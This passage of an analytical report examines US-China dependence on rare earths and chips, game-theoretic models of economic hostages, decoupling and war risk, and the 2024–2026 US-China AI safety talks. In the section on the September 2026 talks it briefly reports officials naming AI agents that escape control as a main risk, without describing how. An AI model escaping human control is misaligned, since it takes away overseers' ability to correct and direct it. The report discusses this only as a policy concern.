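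In this model, economic hostages increase the loss after cooperation ends. At the higher discount rate, if a cut-off raised $c$ from 0.5 to 1 in the enforcement phase, the deal could survive 2.4 years of undetected cheating instead of 1.6. But hostages may also make bargaining harder. Fearon finds that when only one deal is enforceable, the states have nothing to argue about and should settle on it quickly. A hostage can make a second, more lopsided deal enforceable, which gives each state a reason to hold out for the deal it prefers.

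If the cut-offs are already in force during the talks, however, both sides lose more with every year of waiting, and the average delay in the example falls from 2.5 years to about 1.5. Withholding supplies might therefore speed up the talks, but it would use up the hostages meant to guarantee the result. Under the truce most supplies are flowing, so the hostages are intact but there is little pressure on anyone to settle.

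Fearon also considers what happens when neither state knows how much the other would lose without a deal. The state that would lose less holds out longer and is more likely to get its way, so each has a reason to understate its losses. A Chinese negotiator would want to seem untroubled by the loss of American chips, and an American negotiator would play down the need for magnets. But to make their promises believable, each would have to convince the other that it would lose a lot without the deal, and it would have trouble doing so after suggesting otherwise throughout the negotiations.

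## What happens when dependence falls

The threat of losing a supply restrains a government only while it needs that supply. The United States and China are both spending heavily to depend less on each other's supplies, and each success reduces the other's leverage. It is less clear whether this also makes a serious conflict less likely.

### Four ways out of dependence

Buyers can stockpile an input, find another seller, redesign their products to need less of it, or make it themselves. In the earlier formula for when a sender gives way, a stockpile raises $S$, the number of months the sender can last. The other three options bring forward $T$, the date when substitutes arrive, or reduce the monthly harm $h$.

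Stockpiling is the fastest way to reduce dependence. The IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* puts the net operating cost of a stockpile covering a year of exposed imports, for countries outside China, at around $200 million. The stockpile would mostly be a stopgap, because real substitutes for Chinese magnets will take years.

The IEA compares that cost with $6.5 trillion, the value of yearly production outside China that would be at risk if China fully applied its October 2025 controls. The American share is over $1.5 trillion, about ten times the exposed production that Bogmans and colleagues counted. The larger figure is better read as a ceiling than a forecast, but the stockpile would be cheap compared with either estimate.

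Redesign is slower but lasts longer. Manufacturers can put less dysprosium in a magnet, switch to a heavy rare earth that is easier to get, or build motors that need none. Japan did enough of this to cut its total rare-earth demand to 30% below its 2010 level. Recycling could reduce the need for newly mined material by up to 35% by 2050, though most scrap today comes from magnet factories, and most of those are in China.

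### How fast others can replace Chinese refining

China's share of rare-earth refining fell from over 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026). The report projects a further fall to 70% by 2035 if planned projects open on schedule. By the simple power formula, that further fall would cut China's power by more than a third.

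The steps after refining lag behind, though. Existing and announced projects outside China could mine more than 50,000 tonnes of magnet rare earths a year by 2035, but refine less than 40,000 tonnes and turn only about 18,000 tonnes into metals, alloys and magnets. A new mine in Australia does little to reduce a carmaker's dependence on China if the ore still goes there to become a magnet. To meet all demand outside China, magnet capacity would have to grow sixfold on top of planned expansions at existing plants. The IEA estimates the total investment needed over ten years at $60 billion.

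Companies are developing rare earth capacity at several steps of the supply chain, mostly on a small scale. Phoenix Tailings plans a $375 million separation plant in Rochester, New York (Mishra, 2026, *Phoenix Tailings to open $375m rare earth facility in Rochester, NY*). France's Carester was due to open a processing plant before the end of 2026 (Mining Weekly, 2026, *USA Rare Earth seals deal to buy stake in French processor Carester*). Aclara Metals has made magnet-grade metal, but only at a demonstration plant (Mishra, 2026, *Aclara Metals produces neodymium-praseodymium metal at demo plant*). The largest American recycling plant opened in Arizona in September and can process 25,000 tonnes of scrapped components a year, though rare earths make up only part of that weight (Arnoldi, 2026, *Cyclic Materials starts commercial operation of rare earths recovery facility in Arizona*).

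The main obstacle is price, because Chinese producers sell so cheaply that a rival can build a working plant and still go bankrupt. Customers could afford to pay more, since rare earths make up around 40% of a magnet's cost but less than 1% of a car's value. But if one carmaker pays extra and its competitors don't, it gains nothing until the next supply cut-off.

A price floor is meant to solve this. Governments set a minimum price for a mineral and put a tariff on imports that undercut it, so investors know what they can earn. Vice President JD Vance proposed a trading bloc with such floors in February 2026, at a meeting that The Express Tribune (2026) says drew representatives of 55 countries. The meeting also launched a forum called FORGE, which Resources for the Future, an American research institute, describes as a plan to coordinate minerals policies, prices and projects among American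 allies and partners. Later that month USTR (2026), the president's trade office, asked for public comment on how to design an agreement.

By June the plan was in trouble. AsiaOne's *Trump's critical minerals pricing plan faces sceptical G7, divided industry* (2026) reports that European officials wanted to know who would pay the higher prices and how far down the supply chain the support would reach. They had also become less keen on using prices derived from a Pentagon AI model. Washington preferred quick deals with one country at a time, while France and Canada wanted the G7 to lead. *G7 Acts on Critical Minerals as China Tightens Grip* (Francis, 2026) reports that the G7 leaders did agree that month to align their stockpiling, set up a monitoring platform under the IEA, and aim for a 60% cap on rare-earth supply by 2030. Presumably the cap applies to the share from any one supplier. If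 so, the G7's target for 2030 goes further than what the IEA expects worldwide by 2035.

Governments have concluded 114 critical minerals agreements since 2021, according to *Critical minerals agreements* (Cotula, Bulman and colleagues, 2026). *Quad's big critical minerals push* (Hilotin, 2026) reports another effort in November by the Quad, a group made up of the United States, Japan, India and Australia. Cotula and colleagues warn that such deals risk putting the buyers' security ahead of the producing countries' development. That could slow the deals, because a government with ore may prefer to sell to whoever builds a refinery in its country.

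### How fast China can replace foreign chips and tools

Evidence on China's progress is thinner, because its companies publish little about their most sensitive work. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, which generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government aimed to reach that stage by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Even then, China would still be some way from a machine that can run day and night in a factory, which took ASML many years to develop.

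Forecasts for finished AI chips are no more encouraging for Beijing. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's output that year was about 5% of Nvidia's in total computing power. He expected the figure to drop to about 2% by 2027 because Huawei would improve more slowly than Nvidia. McGuire supports the export controls, and his forecast is now a year old. It also compares Huawei with a supplier to the whole world, while China needs only enough chips for itself.

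| Dependence | Forecast or target | Who and when |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese rare-earth refining | 70% of world output in 2035, from 85% in 2025 | IEA, 2026 |
| Chinese magnets | Planned production elsewhere equals a third of mine output there by 2035 | IEA, 2026 |
| Rare-earth supply | Capped at 60% by 2030 (a target) | G7 leaders, June 2026 |
| Foreign EUV machines | First working chips from a Chinese machine in 2028 to 2030 | Reuters, December 2025 |
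| Foreign AI chips | Huawei's output about 2% of Nvidia's in 2027 | McGuire, December 2025 |

The United States and its allies will probably overcome the worst of their dependence before China does, because engineers already understand the processes used in a rare-earth separation plant, whereas only one company has ever sold an EUV machine. In the meantime, China has an advantage. The chipmaking machines it has already bought keep working as long as it can get parts and service, while a magnet factory uses up its stock of dysprosium. A cut-off of tools therefore hurts China slowly, giving it more time to respond than an American car plant had in 2025.

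### How one exit leads to another

A country that reduces its dependence also changes the choices facing everyone else. A payment network becomes more useful as more banks join, and Clayton and colleagues point out that this also makes a threat of exclusion more frightening. A government can protect itself by making its banks rely on the network less. The country gives up some of the gains from trade, which may be worthwhile for it, but the network also becomes less useful to those who stay, so they have less reason to stay.

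A made-up example shows how one country's exit can lead all the others to leave. Ten countries share a payment network, and each gains 1 for every other member. Each also counts its fear of coercion as a loss, which is 9.5 for the most worried country, 8.5 for the next, and so on down to 0.5. With all ten in the network, each gains 9, so the most worried country leaves. The others now gain only 8, so the country with a loss of 8.5 leaves too, and the process continues until nobody is left. Each country is better off leaving when it does, but together they lose the net gain of 40 they had at the start (gains of 90 minus losses of 50).

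Clayton and colleagues call the general result inefficient fragmentation. It need not end in collapse, and governments could avoid much of it. Because power rises steeply near a complete monopoly, they estimate that diversifying a few key inputs would bring much of the security with little overall fragmentation.

The result fits finance, and perhaps cloud computing, better than minerals. When an American carmaker stops buying Chinese magnets, a Japanese one loses little and may gain, because the new American supplier can also sell to Japan. With minerals, the danger may be that countries are too slow to stop relying on Chinese suppliers, since each would rather let another country pay for the expensive first plant. The G7's argument over who should pay looks like an example.

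### A model in which decoupling raises the risk of war

Even a well-planned exit could be dangerous if dependence was helping to keep the peace. *The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2025) uses a model to estimate how much dependence contributes to peace.

Two rivals have a dispute, which could be about anything. War would leave them worse off in total, so some concession would let both avoid it. How much each would concede depends on what it would lose by fighting. The publicly known part of this loss is the opportunity cost of war, roughly the percentage by which a country's consumption would fall. Each leader also has private information, such as how much prestige the war might bring, which can make that leader's overall loss smaller than the economic loss.

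Both leaders then announce how much they would lose from a war. Whoever announces the larger loss makes a concession worth half the difference. Each therefore has a reason to understate their loss, as in Fearon's bargaining over losses. But if both understate, their announcements may imply that the two countries together would gain from a war. No concession can then satisfy both, and the talks fail.

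When both leaders choose their announcements as well as they can, the chance that the talks keep the peace is

$$s = \left(\frac{W_1 + W_2}{\eta}\right)^2$$

up to a maximum of 1. Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the two opportunity costs, and $\eta$ measures how much the leaders' private information can vary. Because of the square, a 1% fall in the joint cost lowers the chance of peace by about 2%.

Mayer and colleagues apply this to the United States and China with trade data from 1995 to 2020. They assume a conventional war that reduces output by 13% in both economies, and they add the usual wartime disruption of trade, as estimated in historical studies. The American cost of war peaks in 2014 at 14.4% of consumption. About 1.3 percentage points of this come from lost trade and the rest from war damage. Nobody can observe $\eta$, so they choose the value at which the chance of peace in 2018 is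 exactly 100%.

They then raise the cost of selling Chinese goods in the United States by 25%. Chinese exports to America fall to about a third of their former level. Both countries then have less to lose from a war, and the chance of settling a dispute peacefully drops by around three percentage points. Decoupling has a benefit in the model, since a less dependent country makes smaller concessions. China's concessions to the United States were worth about 0.2% of American consumption in the mid-1990s and had vanished by 2015, as American dependence grew. But the added risk of war outweighs this benefit. The best American tariff is 8%, compared with 13% if the risk of war is left out, and it reaches 13% again only if the original chance of peace is below 60%.

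The three-point estimate depends heavily on the choice of $\eta$. Suppose the joint cost of war is 28 and decoupling lowers it to 27.6.

| Value of $\eta$ | Chance of peace before | Chance of peace after |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 100% | 100% |
| 28 | 100% | 97% |
| 30 | 87% | 85% |

The middle row corresponds to the main calibration, which puts the two countries right at the point where any loss of trade creates a risk of war. With slightly less private information, the same decoupling would create no such risk. Mayer and colleagues test more dangerous settings in their main simulations, but not safer ones. A nuclear war would also cost far more than 14% of consumption, and if leaders expect that a conventional war could turn nuclear, trade may make hardly any difference. The direction of the effect is plausible, but the estimate of its size is close to a guess.

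In a second paper, *Can sanctions deter wars?*, Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2026) apply a similar model to Ukraine, which halved its imports from Russia after the annexation of Crimea in 2014. They estimate that the cut in imports reduced the consumption Ukraine would lose in a war by nearly two percentage points and raised the probability of war by more than five. Russia had already attacked Ukraine by then, so the case can't show that decoupling started the hostility. Mayer and colleagues also find that the sanctions in force in 2024 might have deterred the 2022 invasion if Western governments had credibly threatened to impose them in 2021.

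### What happened when trade grew

A model's conclusions depend on its assumptions, so it helps to look at what countries did. Friendly countries trade more, so trade would be associated with peace even if it did nothing to cause it. *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by using the spread of cheap air freight between 1962 and 2014. Air freight helped some pairs of countries much more than others, for reasons that had little to do with politics. The sea route from Lithuania to Iraq is about 14,000 kilometres and the direct air route is under 3,000, whereas Germany and Norway were already close by sea.

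A doubling of trade caused in this way lowered the chance of military conflict by roughly 30%, according to CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, which shares an author with the study. A VoxEU column, *Why 'de-risking' may not deliver a large peace dividend*, gives the same figure. The reduction is relative, so a 1% yearly chance of conflict between two countries would fall to 0.7%. The effect was largest in East and South-East Asia. Governments that traded more were also less likely to see each other as rivals. The Soviet Union opened its airspace in 1985, which shortened flights between Western Europe and East Asia, and trade between the two regions rose sharply. A separate test based on that change gave a similar result.

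This is better evidence than most of what came before it. But cheap flights also carried students, tourists and business travellers, who may account for some of the effect. The finding is also an average over all kinds of trade. *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* argues that trade in the early inputs to strategic goods should deter war more than other trade, because an invader can't capture a supply chain that runs through several countries. If that is right, and governments see it the same way, trade in chips should deter war more than trade in soybeans.

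### Copeland on expected trade

The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that leaders' expectations of future trade shape whether economic dependence leads to peace or war. A dependent country that expects trade to continue has good reason to keep the peace. If it expects to be cut off, it fears its dependence and may fight to secure supplies while it still can.

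In his reasoning, the value of dependence varies with the odds that trade will continue. Suppose a country gains 10 from trade but would lose 6 if trade stopped, because it has built its factories around imported inputs. If trade has an 80% chance of continuing, the country's dependence is worth 6.8 on average. If the chance is 30%, it is worth minus 1.2, even though the country imports just as much today.

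Japan in 1941 is the best-known case. It bought most of its oil from the United States, and after the American embargo that summer its reserves shrank every month. Its leaders decided to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies before the fleet ran out of fuel. Critics can reply that Washington imposed the embargo because Japan was already conquering its neighbours, so Japan's gloomy expectations came from the hostility as much as they caused it. Expectations are also hard to measure, and historians who know that a war broke out can usually find evidence that some official was worried beforehand.

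If Copeland is right, the years of decoupling could be more dangerous than either full trade or none. A government that announces a ten-year plan to stop buying from its rival lowers expectations of future trade at once, while most of the dependence remains. Two-month extensions of the truce give neither side much reason to expect trade to last. A long contract for magnets or older chips might do more for peace than a larger volume of trade that could end in January.

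### What war can and cannot teach about cut-offs

All of this concerns military conflict, where lost trade is a side effect that makes fighting more expensive. In economic coercion, a country cuts off trade, or threatens to, in order to put pressure on another. A country can't withhold what it doesn't sell, so less dependence should weaken economic threats even if it makes war slightly more likely.

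Dependence doesn't necessarily make countries threaten each other more. Wesseler (2024), who also used air and sea distances, found that countries that depended on each other imposed fewer sanctions on each other and had fewer military disputes. That part of his evidence is a correlation, which could arise partly because hostility reduces trade. *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade* (Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui, 2026) finds that trade disputes greatly reduce trade, and that retaliation deepens the losses over several months. It estimates that the worsening relations of the past decade have put about $334 billion of trade at risk, half of it between the United States and China.

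Studies of total trade also provide very little evidence about chokepoints, because trade in a metal such as gallium is too small to affect their estimates. The evidence is a reason to avoid cutting trade in general, but it doesn't justify continuing to buy nearly all of one's magnets from a rival. Isabelle Méjean, who co-wrote the war model, discusses rare earths on VoxTalks Economics' *The Safety Paradox* as a case where new trade agreements could serve as insurance.

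### The closing window

Copeland's worry about shrinking supplies has a counterpart for sellers, since a selling country that expects to lose its leverage may decide to use it early. Suppose the sender in the earlier example, whose measure is worth 40, adds two months of stock each year.

| Year | Sender's stocks | Harm from a cut-off | Does the threat work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 months | 90 | Yes |
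| 2 | 4 months | 60 | Yes |
| 3 | 6 months | 30 | No |

A target that wants the whole measure lifted has two years to press for it and gains nothing by waiting for a third year.

A supplier normally benefits from never cutting anyone off, because its customers then have little reason to pay for alternatives. It loses that benefit once they have decided to switch anyway. China may be approaching this position with rare earths. Public finance commitments for critical minerals more than quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, to $65 billion, according to the IEA. Governments have continued to build alternative supplies despite the truce.

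A deal could in theory remove the temptation. The United States could grant a concession now, and China would keep exporting magnets in return. But the United States could withdraw the concession once it had its own magnet factories, and it has no way to commit today to keeping it. In a 1995 article, Fearon described this problem as one of the main reasons countries fight wars that both sides would rather avoid.

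The closing-window argument doesn't fit China's behaviour in November 2026 very well, since China renewed its suspensions when it could have let the gallium ban return. China may expect the window to close slowly, with most magnets still coming from China in 2035. It may also still see some value in restraint. Total investment in critical minerals fell by 9% in 2025, and a new cut-off would raise prices and rescue projects that are short of money. China also supplied virtually all of the recent growth in refined graphite, so it may expect to have other chokepoints when this one has gone.

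The United States will also lose leverage if Chinese chipmakers eventually catch up. Officials who expect this have a reason to tighten controls while they still hurt China. The remote-access rule would fit that motive, though domestic politics explains it at least as well. Each country also has a reason to wait until its own dependence has fallen. The truce suits both as long as each believes it is making better use of the time than the other.

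### Smaller hostages

Falling dependence also weakens any agreement that relies on economic hostages. In the earlier example, a party that could gain 5 by cheating stood to lose a hostage worth 8, so the chance of detection and punishment had to exceed 62.5% to deter it. If new suppliers reduce the hostage's value to 6, the chance must exceed 83.3%. The 30% chance that a trade quarrel has already cut off the supply lowers the hostage's expected value further, to 4.2. This is less than the gain from cheating, so even certain detection and punishment would not deter it.

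A country that needs its rival less can also punish the rival's cheating more readily, because it has less to fear from the response. In the earlier example, the victim detected 90% of violations and punished 60% of those, so a violation had a 54% chance of being punished, which was too low to protect a hostage worth 8. If the United States had its own magnets and would punish 80% of the violations it detected, that chance would rise to 72%, and China would again do better to comply. American diversification would therefore make China's promises more reliable, which would partly compensate for making America's own promises less reliable.

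An agreement can fail long before the dependence ends. If cheating has a 70% chance of being detected and punished, a hostage worth 8 deters it, but no longer does so once the hostage's value falls below about 7.1.

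## AI safety talks and trade bargaining between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China don't yet have an AI safety agreement, so there is no direct evidence of whether mutual dependence would support or undermine one. They have discussed AI risks on and off since 2024 while arguing about chips and minerals throughout. Those talks give some evidence of whether two governments can cooperate on AI safety during a trade dispute.

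Linkage means bargaining over two issues together, so that governments can trade a concession on one for a concession on the other. Suppose that easing a chip control would harm the United States by 10 units and benefit China by 15, while a Chinese safety commitment would harm China by 8 and benefit the United States by 20. Neither government would make its concession for nothing, but if they swap, the United States has a net gain of 10 and China has a net gain of 7. However, linkage also means that a dispute over chips can hold up the safety commitment.

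Compartmentalisation means keeping trade disputes and safety talks from affecting each other. This protects the talks but gives up the gains from exchanging concessions on chips for concessions on safety. Governments can lose both the protection and the gains if they refuse such an exchange and then break off safety talks over chips anyway. China has let other disputes interrupt talks before. In August 2022 it suspended climate talks and several military channels after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and in July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks over American arms sales to the island.

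### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The two governments held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the Foreign Ministry's North America department led the Chinese side, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. American officials raised the misuse of AI, including by China. Chinese officials objected strongly to American restrictions on their AI industry, including the chip controls. The meeting produced no joint statement or shared project.

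Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that the US delegation brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese delegation brought foreign-policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Geopolitechs offers a milder reading, in which Beijing saw the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had used climate talks. In both accounts, China did not treat AI safety as a separate subject.

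In November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, Brookings Institution, 2026) points out that neither president made his restraint depend on the other's. Each side already thought it a good idea, and officials negotiated only when and how to say so. Neither country had much to gain by breaking the promise, so no economic leverage was needed to enforce it. Within weeks, Washington restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory and Beijing banned gallium exports. Neither seems to have withdrawn the Lima statement, though keeping to it did not require either to give anything up.

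The planned second round of the Geneva talks never took place. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) dates the standstill to the start of Trump's second term, and Geopolitechs describes his administration as lukewarm about the idea. On these accounts, the change of government in Washington, rather than the dispute over chips, stopped the talks.

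### Beijing and Washington, 2026

MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model to the public. It gave selected organisations access so they could protect their own systems. None of these organisations was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a request from a Chinese think tank. These events gave both governments a reason to talk that had little to do with trade.

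Trump visited Beijing in mid-May. Treasury Secretary Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices, to keep advanced models away from "non-state actors". On 19 May the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI. Trump was less sure and told Fox News that it was "a little hard" to agree on guardrails with a competitor.

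Chips seem to have played a small part in the Beijing talks. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said they were not a major topic, while Trump first said they hadn't come up and then said they had. Reuters reported during the visit that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. The Fudan University account, published later that month, mentions no deal exchanging these approvals for the new dialogue, and Nvidia had still not delivered the chips by then. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes the silence on export controls partly to Beijing needing relief from them less than before.

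The two governments next discussed AI within their trade negotiations, when Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent met in New York on 20 September. Tariffs and the truce were also on the agenda. China's Commerce Ministry called the discussion the two countries' first dialogue on AI, which leaves out the earlier talks in Geneva, and said it was held under their "economic and trade consultation mechanism" (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent told CNBC that he wanted both sides to agree on the main risks, such as AI agents that escape control and non-state hackers (Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*).

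Trump and Xi confirmed the plan in Washington a few days later. They agreed to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) lists other results of the summit, including the two-month extension of the truce, tariff cuts and Chinese purchases of American coal. The White House also said the two sides were working on American concerns about rare-earth supplies. The announcements did not make the AI channel conditional on any of these trade issues.

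The two governments described their agreement in almost the same words. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as promising the next exchange "by November 2026" and Beijing as promising it "in November 2026". The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, but the Chinese announcement called it AI. This discrepancy is minor, but it is a reason to check American descriptions of what China has accepted against Chinese ones. More seriously, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither side had explained which incidents would justify using the channel.

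### Shenzhen, three days after the chip rule

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and keep human judgment in command (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Two days later the China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to chips.

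Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November and said that the two countries should coordinate more closely, prevent AI risks and make sure that AI always stays under human control, according to Xinhua's official Russian-language account, *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

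Trump then told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He added that "we didn't get into the definition" of minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). So far the phrase describes a shared attitude and doesn't require either government to do anything.

The next day, Bessent was more specific, saying the presidents had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This would go further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But this is the American account, and Xi's published remark was about human control of AI in general. It is also unclear how much involvement would be enough, for example whether it would count if an officer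 approved a long list of targets in a few seconds.

| Meeting | What officials announced | What existed by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | A dialogue on AI risks | One meeting and no second round |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | A statement by both presidents, with no means of checking it |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A new government dialogue | One session in September, during trade talks |
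| Washington, September 2026 | Another exchange in November and an incident channel | No separate session announced, and no public rules for the channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails" and humans in major military decisions | Spoken accounts, with no published definitions |

China counts one meeting of the new dialogue so far, in New York. Bessent said in September that senior officials would discuss AI risks again in Shenzhen. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due on 17 November, and neither government appears to have announced a separate session since. Officials may have met without announcing it, or they may count the presidents' conversation as the November talks. The planned date is weak evidence that they met, since the second round planned after Geneva never happened.

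### Chips for safety

The most direct way to link safety talks to trade would be for Washington to ease chip controls in exchange for stronger safety measures from Beijing. Singer wants Washington to reject any such deal, as he says it did in 2024. He gives little argument for this, but his case for narrower talks suggests one. He writes that Chinese researchers now take extreme risks more seriously. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, has tested models for such risks, and an Anthropic co-founder called its results similar to his company's.

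If China already wants to manage these risks, the United States doesn't need to offer it concessions to do so. China should adopt safety measures that have no downside for it even without getting any chips. Offering concessions might even make things worse, because Beijing would have a reason to delay measures it meant to take anyway and use them as bargaining chips later.

This argument doesn't apply to measures that would set China back, such as delaying a powerful model or restricting who can download it. Swapping chips for commitments would be most useful for these measures, but it would require more trust because the United States can't recall delivered chips, while China could later drop its commitment. If Washington values a kept commitment at 20 but sees only a 40% chance that China will keep it, the commitment is worth 8 on average, which is less than the 10 that Washington would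 lose by selling the chips. Selling them in small batches would help, since Washington could stop at the first violation it noticed. But Chinese developers could still use the chips to train the kind of model that the commitment was meant to restrain.

The chips Washington is willing to sell have also lost some of their bargaining power. Bessent spoke in November of a "paucity of orders" for the H200, and the Fudan University researchers report that Chinese-made processors accounted for more than 41% of AI accelerator shipments in China in 2025. Beijing would presumably prefer newer chips or better chipmaking machines, but Washington has shown no sign of offering those in exchange for safety commitments.

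### Keeping export controls off the table

MacCarthy and Schonander want no bargaining in the AI talks. They borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan, another Carnegie researcher. Each government would share its tests and safeguards and adopt whatever it found useful, without making its own safety measures conditional on the other's. The talks would cover only a few risks that specialists can treat as technical problems, such as cyberattacks, help with making weapons, and model errors that could damage critical infrastructure.

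They consider export controls a separate question and would leave them out of the talks, since someone can want tighter controls and still support cooperation on safety. They apply the same rule to Washington, arguing that American officials should not use the talks to press China to give up open-source models, because Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its industry in the name of safety.

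Chris McGuire, the former Biden official who made the forecast about Huawei's chips, also wants export controls kept out of the talks, although he favours tightening them. But he wants the talks to produce some limits on China's AI development and modest ones on that of the United States. MacCarthy and Schonander think this asks for an arms-control deal before the two sides have built any trust. Their own plan is easier to start and harder to break because it includes no promises. For the same reason, it would do little about a danger that one government had a strong interest in ignoring.

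Even exchanging information can be risky. Singer would bar both sides from explaining how they get models to disclose sensitive data, and from sharing specialised biological knowledge. A good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen may contain information that its designers don't want to spread.

One government also can't exclude a subject from the talks by itself, as the Americans found in Geneva. Separating the AI talks from the trade talks has become harder in 2026, because Bessent and He lead both. The Fudan University researchers attribute Bessent's role partly to the departure of Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, in March. The advantage of this arrangement is that both men have enough authority to make decisions, but if the trade talks break down, there could be no meeting at which to hold the AI dialogue. MacCarthy and Schonander also wanted each side to pair senior officials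 with technical experts, because they blame mismatched delegations for the Geneva talks' drift into politics and trade. The official Chinese report on the New York talks, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), names only economic officials, though specialists may have attended.

### The Chinese case that chip controls undermine trust

The Fudan University researchers call chips the most "readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity in the AI dialogue. Their point has some force because a government can see whether a shipment of chips arrives, but can't easily see how carefully its rival tests models. If Washington is trying to keep China behind, Chinese officials may suspect that American safety proposals have the same purpose. Bessent has encouraged this suspicion by saying that the United States can discuss AI with China because it is ahead, and that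 he wants to spread American values through AI rules.

Rivalry is weak evidence that a government is insincere about safety. A government can want to stay ahead and still want to avoid an accident, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they set up their hotline in 1963, in the middle of an arms race. Washington would also learn little from chip sales about whether China is sincere about safety, because China has other reasons to want them.

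More export licences for H200 chips might not build much trust. American rules give the US government a share of the revenue and require the chips to pass through the United States for testing. The Fudan researchers say this raises Chinese fears of tampering, and doubt that Beijing will build important systems on chips it gets under such conditions.

China's behaviour also counts against the strongest version of the claim. Chip controls may well limit what China will agree to, but they haven't stopped it from talking. It agreed to the incident channel while most of the controls were in force, and Xi called for closer coordination three days after Washington added another one.

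Some of the resistance to deeper commitments comes from Washington and has little to do with chips. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said in October that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)). Trump said in Shenzhen that he would not allow strong regulations meant to control AI. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together" (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026)). If she is right, settling the chip dispute would remove only one obstacle.

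### How much the talks' survival proves

So far, the two governments seem to have kept AI safety talks separate from trade bargaining more than they have linked them. Neither has visibly traded chips for a safety commitment, and the November rule did not end the AI talks. But the rule was an easy test of that separation. China was hosting the summit, which gave it a reason to avoid a public breakdown. It also had little to suspend, since the dialogue had no announced session and the incident channel had no public rules. Suspending the talks would also have put little pressure on Trump, who was never eager for guardrails.

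China's decision to keep talking is only weak evidence that it was determined to keep chips and safety apart, because it had good reasons to keep talking either way. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of China continuing was 95% if it was determined to separate them and 80% if it wasn't. Someone who had thought both equally likely should then raise their estimate that China was determined to separate them from 50% to about 54%. Any other plausible pair of figures would also give a small change.

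Safety commitments that required more of each side would be harder to keep separate from trade disputes. If China had agreed to delay a dangerous model or admit foreign inspectors, it could respond to a new chip rule by threatening to stop. The more Washington valued that cooperation, the more tempted Beijing would be to use it as leverage. The present talks may be safe from trade disputes partly because neither side would lose much without them.

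A dispute over Taiwan may be more likely than one over chips to end the AI safety talks. China suspended talks with the United States in 2022 and 2024, both times over Taiwan, and in Shenzhen Xi told Trump that Washington must handle the island correctly to avoid serious upheaval in relations. A large arms sale to Taiwan could strain the AI dialogue more than the November rule did.

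## Could mutual dependence enforce an AI safety agreement?

The understandings that Washington and Beijing reached in 2026 require too little of either government to need a penalty for violations. A promise to hold back a powerful model would need one, because a government could gain a great deal by secretly breaking it. Researchers have proposed several ways to punish a violator, and each depends on an assumption about who can hurt whom.

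### Expulsion, inspection and sabotage

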